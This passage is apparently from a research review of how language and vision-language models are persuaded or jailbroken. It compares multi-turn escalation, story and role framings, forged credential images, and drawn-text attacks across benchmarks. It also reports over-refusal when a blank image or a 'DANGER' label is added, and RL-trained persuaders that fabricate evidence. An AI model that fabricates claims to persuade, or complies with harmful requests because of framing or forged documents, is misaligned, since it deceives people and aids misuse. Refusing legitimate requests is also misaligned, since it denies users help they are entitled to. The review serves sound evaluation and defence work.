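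r_t = M(p_t),

where M is the target model, p_t is the persuader's message at turn t and r_t is the reply, which depends on that message alone. In a normal conversation the reply would also depend on everything said before. Running the same messages both ways would show what the accumulated conversation contributes. The MUSE results can't show this because the three approaches also use very different wording.

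Some results for "multi-turn" attacks may reflect persistence alone. If ten direct requests each had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of full compliance, at least one would succeed 27 per cent of the time, about as often as rhetoric or escalation. The true figure for plain repetition is probably lower, since a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again. But the comparison still needs repeated direct requests as a control, because it sets one attempt against as many as ten.

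Individual models provide clearer evidence that wording matters. Qwen2.5-Omni fully complied with 0.5 per cent of direct requests and 72 per cent of those using high-pressure rhetoric, far more than repetition could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 2 per cent to zero. This may be the backfire that Meincke and Shapiro described, though a difference of four requests in 200 could easily be due to chance.

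The choice of attacking model also mattered here. On a subset of 50 requests, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker raised full compliance under gradual escalation from 25 to 69 per cent. An attack success rate measured with an automated user therefore depends on both models, and a low rate may mean only that the attacker was weak.

### How far to trust small differences

The strict measure depends on what counts as full compliance, and people often disagree about that. Two annotators who labelled the same 50 answers agreed only moderately on which ones fully complied (kappa = 0.56), and this estimate is rough because there were so few answers.

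The judge model, GPT-5.2, tended to label too many answers as full compliance. In a larger sample, it gave that label to 94 per cent of the answers that people had labelled as full compliance, but people agreed with only 58 per cent of its full-compliance labels. Most of the uncertainty was over whether compliance was full or partial. GPT-4o gave the label more often than GPT-5.2 when both judged the same 190 replies, at 12.1 per cent compared with 4.7 per cent.

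Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between 3 and 75 per cent, but they make the one-point difference between rhetoric and escalation meaningless. A gap of five or even ten points between two models could disappear if the judge were slightly more lenient towards one model's style of answer. Multi-turn scores are also more prone to these errors than single-turn scores, because a ten-turn attempt gives the judge up to ten chances to mistake a partial answer for a full one, and a single mistake makes the attempt count as a success.

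Wang, Lin and colleagues recommend the looser measure for comparisons because the annotators agreed better on it (kappa 0.69). The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Gradual escalation and high-pressure rhetoric look equally effective on the strict measure, but escalation looks twice as effective on the looser one because it produced so many partial answers.

### Talking a model out of a correct answer

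Persuasion can also change a model's answers to questions of fact, where no safety rule is involved. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, then spent three turns arguing for either a wrong answer or the right one. On the general knowledge and reasoning questions, GPT-4o answered 55.85 per cent correctly before persuasion, 27.32 per cent after misleading persuasion and 93.52 per cent after corrective persuasion. It gave up about 51 per cent of its correct answers when someone argued against them, and about 85 per cent of its wrong ones.

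Reinforcement learning can produce a stronger persuader because it rewards a model for results, making whatever led to the reward more likely. Since this training searches for arguments that work, the resulting persuader is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary user. If such a persuader pushed a target's accuracy well below chance, confusion could not explain the drop, and the target would have to be following the arguments to the wrong answers.

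Such training can also reward fabrication. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded persuaders only for shifting a listener's belief. They became better at this but also fabricated more. In one test, with a stubborn listener, the persuader's fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

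When the persuader fabricates evidence, it is harder to say what the target model did wrong. A careful person who heard six specific claims and couldn't check them might change their mind too. A model that abandons a correct answer when the persuader only insists confidently has plainly made a mistake. But a model given convincing false evidence has been misled, much as the school assistant was by the photographed staff card, and giving it a source to check might help more than training it to resist changing its answers.

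### Tracing the error inside a model

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for the point inside a model where persuasion changes the answer. They tested small open versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 (4 to 12 billion parameters) on 489 factual questions with four options each. Each question had nine short appeals for the same wrong option, using logic, credibility or emotion. In the clean version, a neutral sentence replaced the appeal. Depending on the model, 34 to 63 per cent of the answers that were correct in the clean version became wrong after an appeal.

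The study concerns attention heads, small components that each select which earlier tokens to draw on and pass information from them forward. A model has hundreds of heads in successive layers. The researchers used only cases where the model had clearly switched to the intended wrong answer, between 142 and 483 per model. They intervened in four stages.

They began by running the model on the persuasive text while replacing one component's output with its output from the clean version. If the correct answer recovers, that component helped to carry the effect. They scored each component c as

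R(c) = average of [p(correct, with c replaced) − p(correct, persuaded)],

where p is the probability the model gives the correct option. Nearly all the scores were close to zero. In Llama 3, replacing one head raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average, while the next best head managed 12. Each of the other models also had one or two heads that stood out, and the researchers call these decision heads.

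The next intervention separated a decision head's attention from the information it passes on. The researchers restored only the attention pattern from the clean run and kept the information at each position from the persuasive run. In Llama 3, this alone recovered 42 of the 47 points. The head had been copying whichever option it attended to, and persuasion had shifted its attention to the wrong one.

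They then found that the attention depends, to a good approximation, on a single number for each option, f_j = u · r_j, where r_j is the model's internal representation of option j and u is a fixed direction that they estimated from examples. The option with the highest number gets the most attention. When they adjusted the heads to favour a chosen option along this direction, the model picked that option more often. Adjusting the heads along random directions had almost no effect.

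Finally, the researchers looked for the source of the change in earlier layers. They made a version of each appeal that replaced key words, such as the name of a country, with placeholders, and swapped the outputs of individual layers between runs on the two versions. Outputs from the placeholder version restored correct answers, and outputs from the original appeal brought the errors back. The answers hardly changed when the researchers held the decision heads' attention fixed during these swaps, so most of the effect must pass through those heads.

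Together, these results are convincing evidence that early heads read the key words and raise the wrong option's number, the decision heads then shift to that option, and the model outputs it. Each link was tested by intervention, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. The researchers also trained a small correction to the decision heads that made the models harder to persuade, and reversing its sign made them easier to persuade.

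Successful persuasion appears inside the decision heads as a jump from one option to another, not as a gradual loss of confidence. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracks answers over several turns because models can also give in gradually. The two findings are compatible, since each turn might raise the wrong option's score a little, with the answer changing only once that score passes the right option's.

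The main limit, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge, is the multiple-choice format. The decision heads copy one of four labelled options. When a model writes freely, it has no such labels to attend to, and a refusal is usually not on a list of options. A similar process may choose between refusing and complying, but the experiment does not test this.

The heads may also be less specific to persuasion than the title suggests. The researchers gave the models four web pages, one of which contained a planted instruction to select it, and found the same heads involved. These heads may carry forward whichever option the model is about to choose. In the main experiment, the neutral sentence removes the name of the wrong answer along with the argument for it, so some of the effect may come from repeating that name just before the model chooses, rather than from the argument.

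### Whether beliefs and rules fail in the same way

Accepting a false claim and breaking a safety rule can be different weaknesses, even though the model gives in to a user in both cases. If a pupil convinces the school assistant on Wednesday that it is already Friday, the assistant gives out the quiz answers while still following its rule. Another pupil might argue that the rule is bad for learning. The assistant could accept this argument completely and still decline to give out the answers, because the rule does not depend on pupils agreeing with it.

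Kim and Cho draw a similar distinction in *GOODLIAR* (2025). They describe jailbreaking as short-term noncompliance with a developer's policies, and try instead to change what a model accepts as a basic mathematical or philosophical truth.

The essay experiment provides some evidence for keeping the two apart. Opus wrote an essay denying human-caused climate change but insisted on a note calling it one-sided, so it probably complied without coming to believe the claim.

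The two behaviours may also have a common cause. Sun and colleagues cite work linking models' readiness to give way on facts to training that rewards answers people like, and Meincke and colleagues suggested that similar training might strengthen the habits behind compliance. The two also overlap in the factual experiment, where the models had instructions to put accuracy above agreement and not to let the user's confidence decide the answer. Models that switched therefore failed to follow an instruction as well as getting a fact wrong. In multiple-choice tests, it is hard to tell whether a model "believes" its new answer or is only going along with the user.

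Tan and colleagues applied the same persuasion techniques to factual and safety questions, which is the right starting point. But both sets were multiple-choice, so the safety questions measure only whether a model can be persuaded to select a worse option. A model might select that option yet still refuse to write out the forbidden instructions, or do the reverse.

Three kinds of experiment could help show whether persuading a model about facts and persuading it to break its rules exploit the same weakness. First, researchers could copy a model's state at each turn of a conversation that ends in rule-breaking, then question the copy separately about the facts and whether the rule applies. If its answers changed before it complied, and correcting them restored the refusal, false beliefs would be causing the failure. Second, they could find the attention heads involved in factual persuasion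 and, while a user argues for forbidden help, restore the outputs those heads produce without persuasion. If the model then refused in free-form responses, the two failures would share a mechanism. Third, they could train a model to resist misleading claims about ordinary facts, with no safety examples, and test whether it also became harder to persuade to break its rules. No single result would be conclusive, since training can make a model more resistant to persuasion in general, but positive results in all three would be hard to explain if the failures were separate.

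*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, but most of that research concerns facts or open moral and policy questions. In the essay experiment, size made only a small difference to refusals. The tests differ too much for a firm comparison, but running both on one family of models would be straightforward.

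### Changing an answer for good reasons

Training a model never to give way would also prevent users from correcting its mistakes. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, about 44 per cent of GPT-4o's initial answers were wrong, and persuasion corrected most of them.

A useful test therefore has to measure the effects of both misleading and corrective persuasion. A model that always agreed with the user would score 0 per cent after the first and 100 per cent after the second, while one that never changed its answers would keep its original score. GPT-4o was somewhere between them. It changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, which is encouraging, but this may overstate its judgement. It was probably less confident in its wrong answers, so almost any argument might have changed them.

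The user may be right or wrong, so the model should respond to the quality of the user's reasons. It can check a worked calculation or look up a cited passage. The user's confidence provides very little to check, and repeating the same claim adds nothing new.

Good reasons matter for safety rules too, but mainly for deciding whether a rule applies. Pointing out that the anaesthetic in the 2025 Wharton study is not a controlled substance would give GPT-4o mini a fact it could check and a reason to reconsider, unlike praising it, claiming urgency or asking a fourth time.

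## Experiments that change the image and keep the request

A picture can affect a model's answer because of what it shows, such as who is asking or what has just happened, or simply because it is there. To separate these effects, an experiment has to change the image and keep the request the same. MM-SafetyBench could not separate them because it reworded the typed question whenever it added a picture.

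### How a crossed design works

MMJailBench, on which Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, combines every option for each factor with every option for the others. It has 272 harmful intents, six framings, five visual contexts and two instruction carriers, which make 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 inputs. The researchers write each input as

x = (L(h, t, c), V(h, v)),

where L is the instruction, which depends on the intent h, the framing t and the carrier c, and V is the picture, which depends on the intent and the visual context v. The instruction does not depend on v, so each of the five contexts accompanies the same 3,264 instructions. If models comply more often with one context than with another, easier requests or more effective framings cannot be the reason.

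The design separates the effects of different factors, but not the effects of features within a factor. The researchers generated images to suit each intent, using one image generator for identity cards and authorisation documents and another for scenes. The cards and documents also contain text. A difference in effect between documents and scenes could therefore come from authority, the text or the style of the image.

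Attack success depended far more on the model than on the picture. The average attack success rates of GPT-5 and GLM-4.6V differed by about 76 percentage points. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it scored its own answers. Its scores agreed closely with those of human experts (weighted kappa 0.97), so a large error in the overall results is unlikely, but it could still have scored its own answers too leniently.

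### The framing matters more than the picture

The table shows the average attack success rate for each framing, with three models that respond to framing in different ways.

| Framing | All 16 models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 64.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 88.4% |
| Filling in a set structure | 60.0% | 8.8% | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| Academic analysis | 57.3% | 0.7% | 5.4% | 74.4% |
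| Code | 37.4% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 37.1% |
| Safety as the stated reason | 31.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 43.1% |
| Playing a system role | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The strongest and weakest framings differ by about 41 points. For every model, changing the framing affected the result more than switching among the five visual contexts did. InternVL3-8B almost never complied with a request in the system-role framing but nearly always complied when the same request was part of a story, so its refusals depend heavily on wording.

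However, the experiment used only one template for each framing. The system-role template may have done badly because of its wording, or because developers had trained their models on similar prompts. The experiment also didn't test the requests without a framing, so it shows that a story works better than a system role, but not how much better a story works than a plain question.

### What a relevant picture adds

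Wang and colleagues compared the five visual contexts with four controls: a blank image, random noise, a nature photograph and no image. The results are averages over the models.

| Image | Attack success rate | Change from no image |
|---|---|---|
| Document authorising the request | 47.7% | +12.96 |
| Identity card or similar credential | 45.2% | +10.47 |
| Scene of the task being done | 44.9% | +10.10 |
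| Person in a relevant job | 43.6% | +8.83 |
| Picture of danger | 43.2% | +8.45 |
| Blank picture | 37.0% | +2.19 |
| Random noise | 35.5% | +0.76 |
| Nature photograph | 35.5% | +0.72 |
| None | 34.8% | – |

On average, a picture related to the request makes compliance more likely, and an unrelated one makes little difference. Wang and colleagues emphasise authority, arguing that official-looking documents make a request seem legitimate. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because a picture of danger authorises nothing but still raised the compliance rate by 8.45 points, about two thirds of the rise from an authorisation document. At most, the remaining 4.5 points are due to authority.

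Even this remainder is uncertain. Averaging the separate results for each model gives slightly different figures from the table, with authorisation documents only 1.5 points above pictures of danger. The documents produced the highest rate of the five contexts for eight of the 16 models, but the lowest for Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.1V-9B. A simpler explanation for much of the effect is that any relevant picture makes the task more specific. The judge counts an answer as a success only if it gives usable help, so extra detail in the input might turn a vague answer into a successful one.

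GPT-5's success rate varied little, staying between 1.69 and 2.48 per cent in all five contexts. This is partly because a model that refuses nearly everything has little room to change in percentage points. Its rate was about 1.4 times as high with authorisation documents as with pictures of danger, but the difference was only about 22 answers in 3,264. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed in that its rate was relatively high when there was no image.

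### A blank image is not always neutral

Comparing authorisation documents with a blank image helps show whether the documents work because of what they show or because any attachment makes a model more compliant. The average change for blank images was small, which makes the second explanation unlikely for these 16 models as a group, although a blank image may still affect individual models.

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to ordinary typed requests, 100 of them harmful and 100 acceptable but harmful-sounding. The arrows show the change from no image to the blank image.

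| Model | Refused acceptable requests | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

Attaching an irrelevant picture made three of the four models much more cautious. A user who asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 a sensitive but legitimate question is therefore much more likely to be refused if they include such a picture. The picture hardly affected plainly neutral requests, except on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where refusals rose from 1 to 14 per cent. But on Pixtral-12B, an open model, it raised compliance with harmful requests from 48 to 81 per cent, a rise of 33 points. Compliance fell by 18 points on Claude, so averaging the two models would give a rise of 7.5 points and misrepresent both.

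Even blank images differ from one another in their effect. A black picture made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 22 percentage points more of the acceptable requests than a white one of the same size. Making the white picture larger raised refusals by 16 points on Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues ruled out the longer input as the cause by adding an equivalent amount of filler text, which did not raise refusals. Colour and size carry no information about the request, so the extra refusals are hard to defend as sensible caution about images.

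Results from other studies also differ on how much a meaningless picture matters. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested three open models on harmful requests in widely used languages. The average attack success rate was 19 per cent for text alone, 34 per cent with a noise image and 44 per cent with a relevant one, so noise accounted for more than half of the rise. For InternVL3.5, noise had slightly more effect than the relevant picture, while for Llama 3.2 most of the increase came from relevance.

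In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), five of ten models refused more than 90 per cent of directly harmful requests, whether the requests came with a harmful image, a blank image or no image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals fell from 90.7 to 76.9 per cent with a harmful image, and in about half of the changed answers it referred to the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with either image than with none. The outcome usually depended on the text, perhaps because the requests had no elaborate framing. An image probably matters more when the wording has already made the model uncertain.

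### Looking inside Gemma 3

Wang and colleagues also compared Gemma 3 12B's internal states, just before it began to answer, when it was shown authorisation documents and when it was shown pictures of danger. The states differed more in later layers, and the difference grew most sharply at layer 42, near the end of the model. The researchers estimated the average difference between the two states from one set of examples, then found that authorisation documents in new examples shifted the model's state in the same direction, in every category of harm. At layer 42, the model also paid less attention to the words naming the harmful task and to the image.

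The researchers see this as an internal explanation for the extra compliance. This is plausible, because a model that attends less to the harmful words might be less likely to refuse. But two very different pictures should produce different internal states whether or not they affect refusals. The direction could represent an official document, the presence of writing or some other visual difference. Although the internal shift was consistent, behaviour changed only modestly, with Gemma's success rate at 72 per cent for the documents and 65 per cent for the danger images.

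A test of causation would change the internal state directly. The researchers could add the authority direction while Gemma processed a picture of danger, and subtract it while Gemma processed a document. If compliance rose in the first case and fell in the second, while random directions of the same size had no such effect, that would show that the direction helps cause the behaviour. Sun and colleagues used this kind of intervention to study factual persuasion.

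Earlier work on images did include an intervention. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, found that adding an image, even a blank one, moved the internal states of older models towards those they had for safe requests. They compared two averages,

s = mean(safe text) − mean(unsafe text)

m = mean(text with image) − mean(text alone),

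where each mean is taken over the model's internal states at one layer. The more closely m pointed in the direction of s, the more often the model complied with harmful requests. This is still a correlation, but the researchers then removed the part of m that lay along s while the model was running. Refusals improved across five models, with no loss in general performance on two visual reasoning tests. The result supports a causal role for that shift in those models. It doesn't tell us whether Gemma's response to official documents works the same way, especially since newer models can become more cautious when they receive an image.

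### Changing only the heading on a card

A cleaner test of authority keeps the document the same and changes only who appears to have issued it. *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) did this with questions of judgement instead of harmful requests. Each of the 60 questions had two defensible answers. Dessai first found which answer a model normally preferred, then showed it an image with that answer in a student's answer box and the opposite answer on a card. The prompt instructed the model to work independently and ignore any answers or marks in the image.

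Dessai compared three models on the 45 questions where all three had a stable preference. When the card's heading was "alternative answer", the models chose the opposite answer 5.4 per cent of the time. A peer-review heading made no reliable difference. A teacher's heading added 6.9 percentage points and an official answer key added 19.5. The official key had a much smaller effect on GPT-5.6 Luna than on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5.

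Every card showed the same answer in the same position and style, so the results are good evidence that displayed authority itself can change a model's output. It is less clear that the models reasoned badly, because an official key is a sensible way to choose between two defensible answers. Their main error was using the key after being told not to. A model that weighs authority this way might still refuse a harmful request that comes with an official letter.

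### Refusing for a reason that is not there

Images can also make models refuse too often. *SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) studies household instructions that are safe in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, a robot might be asked to put the items from a counter into a glass jar. This is safe if the items are sweets, but not if they are detergent capsules and the jar is labelled as being for children.

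The benchmark has 60 instructions, each with a safe picture and an unsafe one. A judge model sorts the answers into groups, including refusals without a specific reason (R), answers that identify the real hazard (G) and answers that identify some other hazard (H). If N_u is the number of unsafe scenes and N_s the number of safe ones, the three main measures are

refusal rate in unsafe scenes = (R + G + H) / N_u

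grounded refusal rate = G / N_u

false refusal rate in safe scenes = (R + G + H) / N_s.

A refusal is grounded when the model's stated reason matches the danger in the picture. A model that refuses to fill the jar because children might eat the capsules has given a grounded refusal, while one that refuses because the jar might break has not. A test that counted only refusals would treat both as correct. In safe scenes, however, the method counts a model as having behaved correctly even if it cannot see the relevant object.

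Hinojosa and colleagues put labels reading "SAFE" or "DANGER" on the pictures without otherwise changing the scenes.

| Model and label | Refused in unsafe scene | Named the real hazard | Refused in safe scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no label | 65.0% | 51.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, "SAFE" | 58.3% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, "DANGER" | 98.3% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, no label | 86.7% | 78.3% | 23.3% |
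| Qwen3-VL-32B, "SAFE" | 85.0% | 73.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, "DANGER" | 100.0% | 85.0% | 91.7% |

With the "DANGER" label, the larger model refused in every unsafe scene, but also in 55 of the 60 safe ones. It therefore refused the unsafe version and accepted the safe one in only five scenes, compared with at least 38 without a label. The "SAFE" label had much less effect on unsafe scenes, cutting refusals by four scenes for the smaller model and one for the larger. With so few scenes, changes that small could easily be chance.

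Coloured circles had a similar effect. On 67 pairs of scenes from an older benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 73.1 per cent of unsafe requests when red circles marked parts of the picture and the prompt included an instruction to focus on them. With white circles in the same places, it refused 41.8 per cent. In one scene, the model identified a knife inside a microwave when the circle was red, but treated a white circle as a harmless annotation and complied. Red circles also led to more false refusals, 38.8 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent for white ones.

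The most extreme result came from putting a white circle on the object involved in the task and red circles on unrelated objects. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 83.6 per cent of the unsafe requests but never named the real hazard. It also refused 80.6 per cent of the safe requests, so its refusal rate on unsafe scenes alone would be a misleading measure of how careful it is.

Larger commercial models were better at finding hazards, but not always at recognising safe scenes. With unmarked pictures, GPT-5 refused in 59 of the 60 unsafe scenes and named the real danger each time, but it also refused in half of the safe ones. The prompt told models to check for a safety risk first, which may have encouraged them to find one. When the researchers marked parts of the pictures in the older benchmark and told the models to focus there, GPT-5's refusals in unsafe scenes rose by 19 points and its grounded refusals,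 which named the real danger, rose by 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals rose by 34 points, but its grounded refusals rose by only 1.4. The hint apparently helped GPT-5 identify the danger, but mostly made Claude refuse more often without identifying it.

A model can refuse for one reason and give another, so naming a hazard in a refusal doesn't prove that the hazard caused it. A better test would remove only the hazard from the picture and check whether the model still refuses. The paired scenes come close to this, but the researchers generated the safe and unsafe versions separately, so other details may differ.

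### Help that nobody asked for in words

A picture can supply part of the request. If someone photographs a half-built bookcase and asks what comes next, a useful model infers from the photograph that they want assembly instructions. The same ability can lead a model to give harmful help. In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paired pictures of events with questions that did not mention a harmful aim. All eight models they tested sometimes inferred what that aim required and helped with it. Attack success rates on the 375 pairs ranged from 45.6 to 72.3 per cent across the models.

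The sample is smaller than it looks because it consists of 75 scenes in five visual styles. The judge model was also given the harmful aim, whereas the tested model had to infer it. The tested model may therefore have recognised the aim and helped anyway in some successful answers, and seen only an ordinary activity in others. Firmer refusals might fix the first problem, but the second requires the model to better understand how its help would be used.

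### When trusting a credential is an error

A model that sees a staff card in a photograph usually has no way to check it. Refusing to take any account of the card would be excessive, since people rely on unverified information all the time. How much the card should count depends on how often people who are not entitled to help would show one:

odds(entitled, given the card) = odds(entitled) × P(card | entitled) / P(card | not entitled).

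Suppose 20 teachers and 80 pupils ask the school's homework assistant for an answer sheet. If all the teachers and four pupils attach a staff card, 20 of the 24 cards come from teachers. But once pupils learn that a card works, 60 of them might attach one, and only 20 of the 80 cards would be genuine. An assistant that trusted the cards would then be wrong most of the time, even if it read every card correctly. Forgery is also getting easier. Wang and colleagues made their credentials with an image generator whose weights anyone can download.

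A genuine authorisation card might make a security test acceptable, but no document would make it acceptable to help with a harassment campaign. If models treated documents as permission, authorisation should raise compliance most for requests that someone could legitimately authorise. A similar rise for every kind of request would suggest deference, or a general effect of official-looking pictures. The internal shift in Gemma appeared in every category of harm, which fits deference slightly better, but the shift alone doesn't show that compliance rose equally in each category.

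The harm a mistake would do matters too. Wrongly believing a card that entitles a pupil to larger print does almost no harm, but if a false credential gets someone help with causing serious harm, even a small share of forgeries is too many. For the same reason, it is sensible to believe a warning more readily than a permission. Someone who sees "DANGER" on a cupboard should be careful before opening it, even without knowing who put the sign there. Qwen3-VL's response to the label was therefore partly reasonable, but it went too far by refusing instructions in scenes where nothing was wrong.

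When access depends on a person's role, the school can check that role through the login and tell the assistant the result. The assistant should then treat a photographed card much like a typed statement that the user is a teacher, because both are claims by the person who wants access. MMJailBench does not compare the two. A comparison would show whether models give a card more weight because it looks official, even though a user can now generate one almost as easily as typing a sentence.

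## Scoring safety only on inputs the model understood

Suppose for now that a model can only give harmful help with a request it has understood. If u is the share of harmful requests it understands, and c is the share of those it complies with, then

attack success rate = u × c.

If a model understands 60 per cent of harmful requests and complies with half of those, its attack success rate is 0.60 × 0.50 = 30 per cent. If a better image encoder raised its comprehension to 95 per cent, its attack success rate would rise to 47.5 per cent. The model would look much less safe, although its conditional attack success rate c, the share of understood harmful requests it complies with, would still be 50 per cent.

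The raw rate describes the harm a product could do with its current ability to understand inputs. The conditional rate is a better guide to how reliably the model refuses harmful requests it understands, and to what might happen when its understanding improves. Since the conditional rate c is the raw rate divided by u, the share of inputs the model understood, the two rates differ much only when the model misunderstands many inputs.

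### Deciding what a model understood

Researchers can look for signs of misunderstanding in the answer itself. Wang and colleagues did this in MMJailBench, where the judge model, GPT-5, flagged an answer as a mismatch if it only transcribed the picture, repeated the prompt or made no sense. They then calculated

CASR = N_success / (N − N_mismatch),

where N is the number of answers. This needs no extra questions, but it works only if the answer shows whether the model understood.

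The alternative is to ask. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, a benchmark first released in August 2025, gave each model a comprehension probe, a separate harmless question asking it to describe what it perceived in the input. Five judge models compared the description with the original wording of the request and voted on whether the model had understood. They also voted on whether its answer to the real request was harmful and whether it was a refusal. People reviewed the cases where the vote was three to two. The two main measures are

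C-ASR = harmful answers to understood inputs / understood inputs

C-RR = refusals of understood inputs / understood inputs.

These need not add up to 100 per cent, because a model can help safely without refusing. In a check of 500 answers, the judges' vote on comprehension matched the majority of three human annotators 94.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for harm. Comprehension, at least as the probe defines it, seems easier to judge than harm.

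### Results across text, images, video and sound

Pan and colleagues put each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, for a total of 23,328 inputs. Some forms use one kind of input, such as typed text or a recording. Others pair typed text with a picture, video or recording, and the most complex combine typed text and speech with a picture or video. They tested seven open models and four versions of Gemini. The table shows the conditional attack success rate for six of these eleven models and a score for how consistent each model's safety was across the 24 forms.

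| Model | One kind of input | Two kinds | Three kinds | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.83 |

Among the inputs they understood, most of the models gave harmful help more often when the input was more complex. They probably understood fewer of the complex inputs, and if so, rates calculated over all inputs would have hidden part of this increase.

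The consistency score starts from a safety score for each form of input,

safety score = (1 − C-ASR)(1 + 0.5 × C-RR) / 1.5.

A model that refuses everything gets 1, while a model that always answers safely instead of refusing gets 0.67. The score therefore favours refusal over safe help, and the benchmark does not test for over-refusal.

If σ is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores, then

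consistency score = e^(−5σ).

A standard deviation of 0.05 gives a consistency score of 0.78, and one of 0.10 gives 0.61. Unified-IO 2 has the highest consistency score because it is about equally unsafe whatever form the request takes, so the score means little without the level of safety. VITA-1.5, by contrast, looks very safe on single inputs, but testing only those would miss a sevenfold rise.

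Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni exceeded 0.6 on both average safety and consistency. The paper reports an average safety score of 0.78 for both Gemini models, but applying the formula to Gemini 3 Pro's published rates gives about 0.69. That is still above 0.6, but it makes the tie for first place doubtful.

### Typed text and text drawn in images

Drawn text may have had a lower attack success rate in MMJailBench because the models sometimes failed to read it. The conditional rates test this explanation.

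| Instruction carrier | Misunderstood | Attack success rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 0.37% | 50.70% | 50.89% |
| Text in an image | 4.14% | 40.59% | 42.34% |
| Difference | | 10.11 points | 8.55 points |

Removing the misunderstood inputs narrows the gap by only about 1.6 points, so misreading explains roughly 15 per cent of the gap. For misreading to explain all of it, the models would have had to misunderstand about 20 per cent of the drawn instructions, five times as many as GPT-5 flagged.

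GPT-5 may have missed some misread images. Human experts agreed with 96.3 per cent of its mismatch labels. If half of the answers they checked were to drawn text, and every disagreement was a misread image that GPT-5 had missed, the models would have misunderstood about 11.5 per cent of the drawn instructions. The conditional rate would then be about 46 per cent, still about 5 points below the rate for typed text.

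However, the average describes most of the models poorly. The difference in compliance between typed and drawn text was 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and about 34 points each for Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but under 5 points for seven other models. Wang and colleagues publish only the size of each model's difference, not its direction, but all three of these models must have complied more with typed text to produce the overall average. They account for about three quarters of the 10-point gap. Across the other 13 models, compliance averaged only about 3 points higher with typed text, and at least two of them must have complied more with drawn text.

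This also limits what we can conclude about any one model from the conditional rates. Each model gave 8,160 answers to drawn instructions, and GPT-5 flagged about 5,400 of the models' answers as mismatches. If most of the mismatches came from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, misreading could explain much of that model's difference but little of the average difference. Checking this would require a separate conditional rate for each model.

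The cause of the rest of the gap is unclear. Models may treat words in a picture more as something to describe than as an instruction to follow, which would make them less useful to an attacker without making them more cautious. Or developers may have added requests written in pictures to their safety training after FigStep made the weakness public in 2023. The gap was between 5.8 and 12.5 points in all 18 types of harm the benchmark covers, so it probably doesn't come from training on a few sensitive topics. Current models also seem to recognise harmful words in pictures quite well. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, refusal rates for a neutral typed question ranged across models from 61 to 100 per cent when the picture contained harmful text, and from 10 to 93 per cent when it was an ordinary picture of something harmful. The two cases are not fully comparable, though,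 because a picture without words contains no request to refuse.

### Why other tests rank the inputs differently

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, found almost the reverse. For some models, image and audio versions of harmful requests succeeded far more often than typed ones.

The study did not check whether models understood the inputs, but doing so would not reconcile its results with MMJailBench's. Excluding misunderstood inputs can only raise a success rate, and models are more likely to misunderstand a picture or recording than typed text, so the correction would probably make the image and audio versions look even more effective. Only 21 of Llama 4 Scout's 760 answers repeated the input or went off topic, and excluding them would raise the overall success rate against it from 40 to 41 per cent.

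The explanation must lie in the large differences between the tests. Kumar and colleagues converted the requests into images and recordings and then altered most of these, so their results combine the effect of the carrier with that of the alterations. Plain synthetic speech was a much less effective attack than altered speech. It almost never worked in most categories, and its success rate never exceeded 25 per cent. The typed baseline was also small, at 190 prompts against 570 images and 1,140 recordings, and the researchers had dropped types of sample that had little effect on the models they were testing. Their comparison of GPT-4o's typed and audio results also involves two different models, because the recordings went to a separate audio version.

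The baselines also differed. Typed requests nearly always failed in the Enkrypt study, so other versions could hardly succeed less often, whereas typed requests in MMJailBench succeeded half the time. Wang and colleagues provide the better test of the carrier alone because they kept the wording the same. The Enkrypt study is more informative about how weak some models' defences were against altered inputs.

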